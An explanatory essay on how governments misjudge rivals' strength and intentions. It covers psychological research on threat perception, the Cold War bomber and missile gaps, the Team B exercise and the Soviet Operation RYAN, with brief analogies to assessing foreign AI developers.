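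Kahneman and Renshon claim that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently uncovered favour *hawks*, people inclined toward suspicion and force, over *doves*, people inclined toward conciliation. They acknowledge that the experiments did not involve conflicts between states, that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and that they found "no deep reason" for the pattern. One of the biases they list, overconfidence, also makes a rival look weaker than it is. The case that people assume the worst is therefore better for a rival's motives than for its strength.

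### Spirals and deterrence

Whether suspicion is a mistake depends on the rival. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways a state can misjudge its rival. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call them the spiral model and the deterrence model. In both, a state adopts a policy in the false hope that its rival will comply, and the policy leads to war.

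In the *spiral model*, the rival is mainly afraid. The state mistakes the rival's defensive measures for aggression and responds with threats, which frighten the rival into arming further. The remedy is reassurance. In the *deterrence model*, the rival really is an aggressor. Concessions or weak threats convince it that the state will not fight, so reassurance leads to disaster. The standard examples are the First World War for the spiral and the Second for the failure of deterrence.

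Jervis argued in an earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), that the two camps in the Cold War debate disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted rather than about theory or morality. He found that the spiral theorists offered little or no evidence for their belief that it was acting out of fear. In his 1976 book he advised people debating policy to ask what the adversary could do that would test their view. Someone who calls a foreign developer reckless should likewise be able to say what conduct would change their mind.

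Some spirals involve no misperception. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes distinguishes conflicts that feed on misperception from tragic ones, which come from real competition for security. The high-enmity race between two well-informed states is tragic in this sense, so better estimates would not stop it.

### What leaders and analysts look at

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines which signals officials use to judge an adversary's intentions. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, including an opposing leader's tone of voice and mood, while intelligence agencies relied on counts of weapons, which they could track year after year.

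The agencies' method could become circular. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. A pessimistic assumption would then look like a finding. AI analysts face a similar temptation to reason this way, since they can count chips but seldom see a foreign developer's safety tests.

Leaders' prior beliefs also determined which acts they counted as evidence. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still believed that the Soviet Union was expansionist after Mikhail Gorbachev, its last leader, had made very large concessions. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought it merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right. Her evidence shows how leaders can keep either a harsher or a milder view of a rival despite events that seem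 to contradict it, but it gives little support to the idea that they automatically assume the worst.

### Who gains from alarm

An air force that warns of enemy bombers may get more bombers of its own, and the firms that build them get the orders. Politicians get an issue to campaign on, as they did with the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s. An AI developer that warns of Chinese recklessness may hope for lighter rules or public money.

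A motive to exaggerate a threat does not show that anyone did so. Yarhi-Milo found no support for the view that senior officials merely reflected the interests of their departments. Weinberger and Vance defended their opinions long after leaving office. In 1930s Britain the Foreign Office was more alarmed about Germany than the military chiefs were, although the armed forces stood to gain more from rearmament.

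Interests can bias the estimates people hear even when every analyst is honest, because someone chooses which estimate to repeat. If four analysts put the chance that a rival is reckless at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, a company that wants faster permits will quote the 60% estimate. Choosing which analysts to ask has the same effect, which is one complaint about Team B, the outside panel that reassessed Soviet aims in 1976.

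### Measuring and correcting the error

Beliefs about a foreign government's motives are usually impossible to check, so psychologists have studied groups whose opinions they can poll. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) reports seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 participants in all, mostly American Democrats and Republicans. In one experiment with 408 people, some read that their own party was trying to change a rule at the other party's expense, and guessed how much the other side would dislike it. Others read that the opposing party was doing this to them, and said how much they disliked it.

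People greatly overestimated how much the other party disliked the proposal. The odds ratios were between 3.9 and 4.5, so if the real dislike averaged 50 on a 100-point scale, people would have guessed roughly 80. A sample of 536 people that resembled the American population exaggerated less, with odds ratios of about 2. When the proposal would have helped the other party, 499 people showed no such bias, so competition seems to cause the error.

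Lees and Cikara then tried correcting the exaggeration in an experiment with 1,122 people. Those who saw the other side's real answers rated it about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale of deliberate obstruction (plausible range about 0.5 to 7.7). The correction worked best on the people who had been most mistaken. A week later the researchers found no effect, though probably too few people had returned to detect a small one. Ruggeri et al., in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries and found both the exaggeration and the benefit of correcting it.

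In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found a larger error. Their 4,741 participants overestimated the other party's support for violence, or its willingness to use it, by 245% to 442%, so their estimates were about three and a half to five and a half times the true level. Learning the true level cut people's own support for violence by 34% and their willingness to take part by 44%. The effect on willingness lasted at least a month.

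Later work has been less encouraging about correcting these beliefs. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information, as officials nearly always do. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, followed 9,810 people and found that their beliefs about the other party fluctuated so much that the effect of a correction would probably disappear within a month. They also judged the evidence from 67 earlier statistical tests to be weak, and found no consistent effect in their own experiments on 2,846 people. The exaggeration seems well established, but it is doubtful that correcting it has lasting benefits.

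These experiments concern domestic partisans, and most participants were ordinary citizens with no responsibility for policy. However, Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices* that correcting legislators' exaggerated beliefs about the other side reduced the legislators' own support for such practices. In all of these studies, the researchers could correct people's beliefs because they had surveyed the other side, but nobody has a similar survey of what foreign AI developers would do under pressure.

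### Errors toward comfort

Estimates can also be too hopeful. The War on the Rocks article notes that American analysts judged in 1962 that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba. In 1973, American and Israeli agencies thought Arab armies would not attack, despite seeing military activity that pointed to an attack. The Cuban mistake is commonly explained by mirror imaging, meaning that analysts assumed the move looked too risky to Moscow because it looked too risky to Washington.

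In Britain, both ways of judging Germany went wrong. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, and others excused his conduct as a reaction to the harsh peace of 1919. The military chiefs counted weapons. Yarhi-Milo notes that in April 1938 they did not expect Germany to be ready for war until January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that explaining Hitler's conduct by his character would have worked better here than explaining it by his circumstances.

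*Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (Opinio Juris, 2007) reports the journalist Matthew Continetti's objection that doves make the attribution error just as often, because they take docility at face value in the same way that hawks take hostility at face value. Famous cases cannot show how often each side errs. Jervis observed that scholars prefer to study wars, so they know little about how accurately states see each other in peacetime.

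### In defence of assuming the worst

Some scholars think that states should lean toward the worst case on purpose. John Mearsheimer, the best-known defender of offensive realism, a theory of international relations, holds that states must "assume the worst" about one another's intentions because no higher authority will protect them. Intentions are hard to see and can change quickly, whereas an army takes years to build. The same argument applies to AI. A careful laboratory could become less careful if it got a new director or a frightened government ordered it to hurry, and it would still have its computing power.

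This is a good reason to prepare for a rival that turns reckless, especially where the harm would be irreversible, but the likelihood of that still matters because some preparations increase it. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to return in 1978. Israeli hawks argued correctly that the territory would be invaluable in a war. But the danger was the chance of a war multiplied by the chance of losing it, and returning the Sinai could make war less likely.

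Assuming that war is certain can lead to the more dangerous choice, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that if Israel kept the Sinai, it would face a 30% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing if war came, for a total risk of defeat of 3%. Returning the territory might cut the chance of war to 5% but raise the chance of losing one to 30%, for a total of 1.5%. Anyone who assumed that war was coming would compare only the 10% and 30% chances of losing and keep the territory, doubling the risk of defeat. Decades of peace with Egypt suggest that the hawks were wrong, though one case cannot prove it.

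People make this mistake even with small sums of money. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, which offered either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% preferred the sure $30. When the same odds came as a single choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. Most people had treated the second stage as if they were certain to reach it.

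The political scientist Richard Betts, who studied intelligence failures, listed worst-case analysis among the popular remedies that are either impractical or create new problems. For example, an agency that always reports the worst case gives its government the same warning about a 2% danger as about a 60% one.

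## How did the United States overcount Soviet bombers and missiles, and what corrected it?

A rival's motives are hard to check, but a later count can show whether an estimate of its weapons was right. In the 1950s the United States badly overestimated Soviet forces twice. The *bomber gap* was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range bombers than the United States. The *missile gap*, which replaced it from 1957, was the same belief about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour.

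The official forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates, which a board under the director of the CIA drafted from contributions by the armed services, the State Department and other agencies. Any agency that disagreed could add a footnote. Many of the estimates are now public. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird, contains an internal history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a more critical chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

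### The bomber gap

In April 1954, American air attachés at the Moscow embassy saw 12 to 20 new jet bombers rehearsing for the May Day air show. American analysts called the plane the Bison and thought it might be able to reach the United States. On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, the attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in groups of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it showed, or about 56.

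CIA analysts thought at the time that the display might be a fluke, or that the Soviets had flown every Bison they owned. In a popular version of the story, the same planes circled back and passed the crowd twice. Kaplan writes that analysts suggested this years later and that nobody has confirmed it.

The display strengthened an existing fear. According to the Cold War Museum, an estimate in May 1955, two months before Aviation Day, forecast 600 long-range bombers by 1960, and Soviet air displays then led analysts to more than double that number. Kaplan gives lower figures of 500 bombers in the 1956 estimate and 600 to 800 Bisons in the Air Force's highest forecast.

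These forecasts came mostly from calculations about one factory. The Soviets built every Bison at the Fili plant in Moscow, and the Air Force estimated the plant's floor space from German wartime photographs. It then assumed that the plant ran two shifts, that workers would get faster with practice at the rate American aircraft makers had observed, and that a second plant would open. These assumptions led to a forecast of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies also suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy what analysts thought were their targets. Neither figure came from counting bombers, but their agreement seemed to confirm the forecast.

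The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but its economists were responsible for estimating Soviet military spending, so they asked for the bomber data. Led by Ed Proctor, they studied the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs and found numbers such as 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave dates of manufacture, which showed that the plant had not had time to build the missing planes. Proctor's team concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, not ten, and so was producing about half as many as the Air Force believed.

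The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. If the plant had built in tens, about half of all Bisons would have had tail numbers ending in 5 to 9. The chance of seeing none of those would be 1 in 32 among five planes photographed at random and about 1 in 1,000 among ten. The CIA economists considered their result solid, but their director, Allen Dulles, hesitated to side with economists over the Air Force on a question about aircraft.

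In 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above Soviet air defences. *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, the Cold War Museum's history, reports that flights between 20 June and 10 July photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The history cautions that this finding alone could not show what the factories were doing.

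In another widely repeated account, a U-2 photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield near Leningrad on 9 July, and analysts multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases, although the 30 planes were the entire fleet. Both accounts can be true if the airfield received new planes from the factory and was not one of the nine operational bases. The story illustrates a biased sample well, but the evidence for the factory calculations is better.

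The White House used the U-2 photographs to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. By August 1960 the official estimate, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, put the number of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers at 135, less than a quarter of the 600 forecast in 1955.

### From bombers to missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. American estimators then dropped their high bomber forecasts. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" and kept the number 500. Even the CIA analysts who had disproved the bomber forecast believed the Soviet Union wanted a force large enough to destroy American forces on the ground, so they could treat the missing bombers as a sign that Moscow had chosen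 missiles instead.

Sources disagree about when the Soviet Union was forecast to have 500 missiles. Kaplan describes a November 1957 forecast that predicted the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets ran a crash programme. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes a December forecast that predicted mid-1960 to mid-1961.

Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but it did not show how many they would build. The rocket, which American analysts called the SS-6, was a good space launcher but an awkward weapon, because it needed enormous launch facilities and used extremely cold fuel that crews could not keep in it for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

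Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Proctor, who had seen through the bomber forecasts, accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

Officials also compared a worst-case assumption about Soviet forces with a most-likely estimate of American ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, they set the number of missiles the Soviets could build against the number the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now gave probable Soviet numbers. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing that month, demanded to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

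Missile tests were a better guide. By the summer of 1958, American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the CIA must be missing many more. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so the Soviets could not have the forecast 500 ready by 1961 after only six. Lanphier doubted the test count rather than the forecast. An official committee found no missing tests, and his informants may have counted shorter-range missiles by mistake. Over the next few months, Dulles's staff accepted that the forecast was wrong.

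A panel of outside experts reached a similar view in August 1959. It had expected 30 to 40 tests by then but learned of only 25, and concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort.

### The forecasts and the count

From 1959 the estimators focused on launchers (the pads and equipment that can fire a missile) because the Soviets could not use a missile without one. The table shows how many ICBM launchers different agencies forecast. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last estimate comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

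| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: CIA or majority | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1961: Army and Navy | Mid-1963: CIA or majority | Mid-1963: Air Force | Mid-1963: Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of majority range | 350–450 | 640 | low end of majority range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
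| September 1961 | 10–25 (at that date) | about 50 | 10–25 (at that date) | 75–125 | about 250 | 75–125 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

Parkinson and Potter report that the actual numbers come from CIA analysis later in the 1960s. In August 1960, the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was 50 times too high. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, still forecast more than 12 times the real number. A figure halfway between the agencies' forecasts would also have been far too high.

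American analysts all erred in the same direction because they took continued Soviet testing of the SS-6 as a sign that it would be widely deployed. British analysts had much the same raw evidence but different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate. They did worse on medium-range missiles, so they were not simply better at estimating.

In June 1961, most estimators still believed the Soviets already had at least 50 launchers. That month the CIA (1961) explained that missiles were harder to estimate than bombers. Analysts had good information on bomber production, but for missiles they relied far more on indirect evidence and their ideas about Soviet planning, and could see the trends "at best only dimly".

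### Looking for launch sites that were not there

In early 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and judged four others possible. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they found no sign of work on that scale.

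According to the CIA's review, the estimators did not take the lack of firm evidence of launchers as a strong sign that the missiles were not there, because American intelligence could not monitor most of the Soviet Union. Sherman Kent, who ran the board that wrote the estimates, said in a 1961 briefing note that he would have preferred to give no numbers but felt obliged to because the missile was so dangerous.

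In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, though his own forecast was still much too high.

At the other extreme, intelligence officers in Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. No photograph could refute this theory, because even if a field looked empty, a missile might be in the building next to it.

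The U-2 could not cover enough ground to settle the argument over the size of the Soviet missile programme. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that judging its size meant searching a great deal of territory. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2. His planned route would have taken him over Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where the Soviets were building ICBM sites.

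Eisenhower was less worried than his critics because he had checked an earlier forecast. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the predicted bomber gap. Goodpaster found that the old estimates had relied on false assumptions about production, including a second Bison plant. But the U-2 flights were secret, so Eisenhower could not show Congress why he doubted the new forecasts. Senators who heard mainly from the Air Force thought he was complacent.

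### Corona and Penkovsky

In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a secret photographic satellite. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. The satellite photographs were much less sharp but covered far more territory. A second mission in December photographed an ICBM site.

Evidence also came from Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence who contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was exaggerating a force that barely existed, but he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone was not enough, since he could have been mistaken or working for the Soviets.

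Other evidence had weakened the assumption about the SS-6. After an explosion at Tyuratam in October 1960, analysts worked out that a different ICBM had blown up before its first test flight. Launches in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were developing two new models, which made it more plausible that they had skipped mass deployment of the SS-6.

In June 1961 the estimators still could not tell whether they had found few launchers because coverage was poor or because few existed. That summer, Corona satellite photographs showed two ICBM complexes and ruled out many other suspected sites. The outside experts met again in early September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads. NIE 11-8/1-61, issued on 21 September, put the force at 10 to 25, though the Air Force still estimated about 50.

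Incomplete coverage could support this conclusion because the earlier forecasts were so high. The estimators thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. If the Soviets had had 200 launchers in 25 complexes of eight, and each complex had an even chance of appearing in the photographs, analysts should have found 12 or 13. They would have found five or fewer only about once in 500 tries. The same photographs could not rule out two or three undetected complexes. The calculation also assumes that the Soviets had not concentrated their launchers in areas that satellites had not yet photographed.

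The new evidence firmly supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 Soviet medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe, so it did not make every Soviet force look smaller.

### What the correction changed

Four days after the estimate, its main finding was published by the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the idea of a missile gap. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made the point officially in a speech to business leaders. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used. Khrushchev was pressing the West to leave Berlin, and the speech showed him that Washington knew he was bluffing.

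American missile programmes kept growing. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that it favoured the United States. Kennedy still asked Congress the next month for more money for Polaris missile submarines and Minuteman ICBMs. The United States had 57 ICBMs in the autumn of 1961. By 1967 it had 1,054, plus 656 missiles on submarines.

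One reason is that supporters of a larger force had another argument. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, argued that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack, not how many missiles each side had. This was a good reason to build submarines and underground silos even without a missile gap, but the urgency still depended on how many missiles the Soviets had. RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought was cautious. They received only Air Force estimates, so they did not know that other agencies were forecasting 50.

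The correction probably limited the build-up. The Air Force had wanted several thousand ICBMs, and Bird and Bird write that the new estimate gave the government a better basis for its purchases in 1962 and 1963. But in 1967 President Johnson, who had led the angriest hearing on the missile gap, told an audience that satellite photographs had shown earlier guesses to be far too high, and that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

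Within days of Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered with threats of his own. On 30 October the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. The following year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, though he also wanted to protect Cuba. Exposing Soviet weakness may therefore have encouraged the Soviet Union to catch up, but new Soviet ICBMs were already on the way.

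### Forecasts that were too low

In a 1974 article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter attacked the belief that American officials always exaggerated Soviet strength. He compared 51 official forecasts from the 1960s and early 1970s with the numbers of missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later had. By his count, even the high end of the forecast reached the real number only nine times. The historian Michael Howard thought Wohlstetter "tore to pieces" the claim that Soviet weapons policy was simply a reaction to American threats (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). The article helped prompt the Team B exercise of 1976.

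The CIA's own history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, largely supports his numbers. It acknowledges that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as earlier ones had overestimated them, but adds that the later error was much smaller as a share of the force. An error of 150 launchers is about 38 times a force of four, but only 15% of a force of 1,000.

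Critics of the pessimists reasonably replied that starting the count in the 1960s leaves out the bomber and missile gaps, and that counting only launchers and bombers leaves out other things analysts overestimated. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that some later projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, a number it never approached. During the debate over the SALT II arms treaty in the late 1970s, an essay in The New York Review of Books argued that twenty years of frightening predictions gave little reason to believe the latest ones.

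In the late 1950s, analysts expected the Soviets to build nearly as many missiles as they could, but the Soviets built very few. In the 1960s, analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States, especially after Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964. The assumption that forecasts of a rival are always too high would have been wrong just as the Soviet build-up began in earnest. Some estimators may also have grown cautious after their overestimate was exposed in 1961, though this is hard to separate from the change in Soviet policy.

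### What the photographs could not show

Satellite photographs made it much easier to count launchers that the Soviets had already built or started building. Because a site took about two years to complete, the photographs also helped with short-term forecasts. In September 1961 the estimators forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. A later estimate published by the State Department gives 105 to 120 for October 1963.

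Longer forecasts depended on Soviet decisions that photographs could not reveal. In 1961 the estimators declined to give a figure beyond mid-1963, noting that Soviet leaders might not yet have decided how many missiles they wanted. Two years later, they again forecast about six years ahead in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

Even at known sites, photographs of the medium-range launchers did not show which type of missile each would use or whether every site was ready. Two of the five ICBM complexes were in places that nobody had suspected, so there could have been others.

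The photographs also could not settle the disagreement over what the missiles were for. Most estimators thought that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to deter an attack, or to strike first if they believed one was coming. Air Force intelligence thought those leaders wanted enough superiority to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it.

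## What happened when the estimate concerned a rival's intentions?

Satellite images largely established how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, but not what its leaders intended to do with them. In 1976 the American government asked a panel of outside critics to judge those intentions. By 1983 Soviet intelligence officers suspected the United States of preparing a surprise attack and were trying to work out whether it was. In 2002 American and British analysts had to judge whether Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction or had none left.

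### Team B and Soviet aims

The official estimates of the 1960s had forecast too few Soviet missiles, and some government advisers thought the estimators still took the Soviet threat too lightly. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, proposed a *competitive analysis*, in which separate teams judge the same evidence and argue for different conclusions. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board wrote to President Ford about it in August 1975. William Colby, then director of the CIA, put off the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

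Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members had at most twelve weeks. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) explains that they had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimators believed. The organisers deliberately chose people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. A CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, confirms that the members came "by design" from among the critics.

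Team B mainly accused American estimators of mirror imaging, which meant assuming that Soviet leaders shared the American view of nuclear war as mutual suicide. Pipes and his colleagues thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted superiority in every kind of force, and were using the calmer relations of the 1970s to pursue global dominance. They warned that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. They relied heavily on Soviet military doctrine and political behaviour, which they thought the estimators had neglected in favour of photographs and other technical data. They also pointed to the scale of Soviet programmes, including civil defence.

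Team B's treatment of submarines shows how people can hold on to an expectation despite a lack of evidence. American missile submarines were hard to destroy because the Soviets could not find them at sea. Navies usually listen for submarines, but Soviet scientists were also studying other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or magnetic effects. The official estimators gave the Soviets little chance of success within ten years. Team B had found no working system either, but it wrote that after so much spending "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

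That inference is backwards. Finding nothing should have made the panel slightly less suspicious, as with a secretive laboratory that shows no signs of recklessness. Heavy spending was a reason to be more suspicious from the start. Team B had a stronger argument when it objected that the estimators had treated the chance of a breakthrough as zero.

In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, former CIA estimator Raymond Garthoff later checked the panel's claims and found nearly all of its criticisms wrong. The table gives his main findings.

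| Team B's position in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
| The Backfire could serve as an intercontinental bomber | The Soviets trained and deployed it for targets in Europe and Asia |
| The Soviets would field a mobile defence against ballistic missiles | They did not |
| The Soviets might convert medium-range SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | They converted none |
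| The needs of the civilian economy would not limit Soviet strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |
| Within ten years the Soviets might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was urging disarmament |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. Gorbachev was not in power in 1976, so his policy cannot show what Leonid Brezhnev's government wanted. The slowdown in spending is a better test because it happened under the leaders Team B was describing.

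The evidence supports part of Team B's case about Soviet doctrine. A CIA study released by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes Soviet doctrine for nuclear war as strongly biased towards striking first on a massive scale. But as Betts, a scholar of intelligence failures, pointed out, a country can plan to win a war if one comes without wanting to start one. Interviews with former Soviet officials, summarised by the History News Network, suggest that fear played a part. The officials recalled feeling insecure even when they had more ICBMs than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive.

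Government agencies dissented from the official estimate of December 1976 in both directions. Air Force intelligence went about as far as Team B, while the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Soviet leaders expected any gain over the next ten years that would substantially change their behaviour. Garthoff judges that Team B had little direct effect on the estimates, beyond making some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraging the Air Force. It had more effect in public, because somebody leaked its conclusions to the press. By 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought its view had gone "from heresy to respectability".

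The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of the idea behind the exercise but not of how it was carried out. The two technical panels had argued productively with the government's analysts. But the committee found that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, and that the CIA had sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He saw value in worst-case analysis but thought the president also needed a best judgment of what was likely to happen.

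Moynihan answered that a panel meant to challenge a consensus has to disagree with it. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right. Both had a point, but Moynihan's example also shows that whoever chooses a one-sided panel must already know in which direction the official estimate is wrong. Team B's sponsors had the underestimates of the 1960s in mind, yet Garthoff reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces.

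Correction was slow and incomplete. Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978 led the official estimators themselves to overrate the missiles' accuracy, and they did not recognise the mistake until 1983. The claims about Soviet aims lasted longer. Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, and the introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still argues that American analysts make some of the errors that Team B identified.

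### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

Soviet officials reasoned about the United States much as Team B reasoned about them. New American missiles were accurate enough to hit Soviet silos, others were about to arrive in Western Europe, and in March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against ballistic missiles. Together these might let the United States strike first and survive the reply. Senior Soviet commanders also remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941. The KGB, the Soviet security service, drew a working assumption from these capabilities and memories that the West might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It set up Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect the preparations.

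*The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes the signs officers were to look for. Some were military, such as the distribution of protective suits or faster maintenance of nuclear missiles. Others included full car parks at government offices, secretaries arriving at unusual hours, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their treasures. The list grew to 292 items and was not final until 1986.

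Most of these things also happen in peacetime. If each of the 292 signs had a 5% chance of appearing in any week for an innocent reason, an ordinary week would produce about 15 alarms. Headquarters could learn something from the alarms only if it knew how many to expect in a normal week.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, recalled that foreign posts had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". Readers in Moscow could therefore mistake reports that the officers doubted for sincere warnings. Many insiders dismissed RYAN, including Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence and called it a "burdensome waste of time". Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB until 1982 and then the country, told his East German counterpart in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start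 one.

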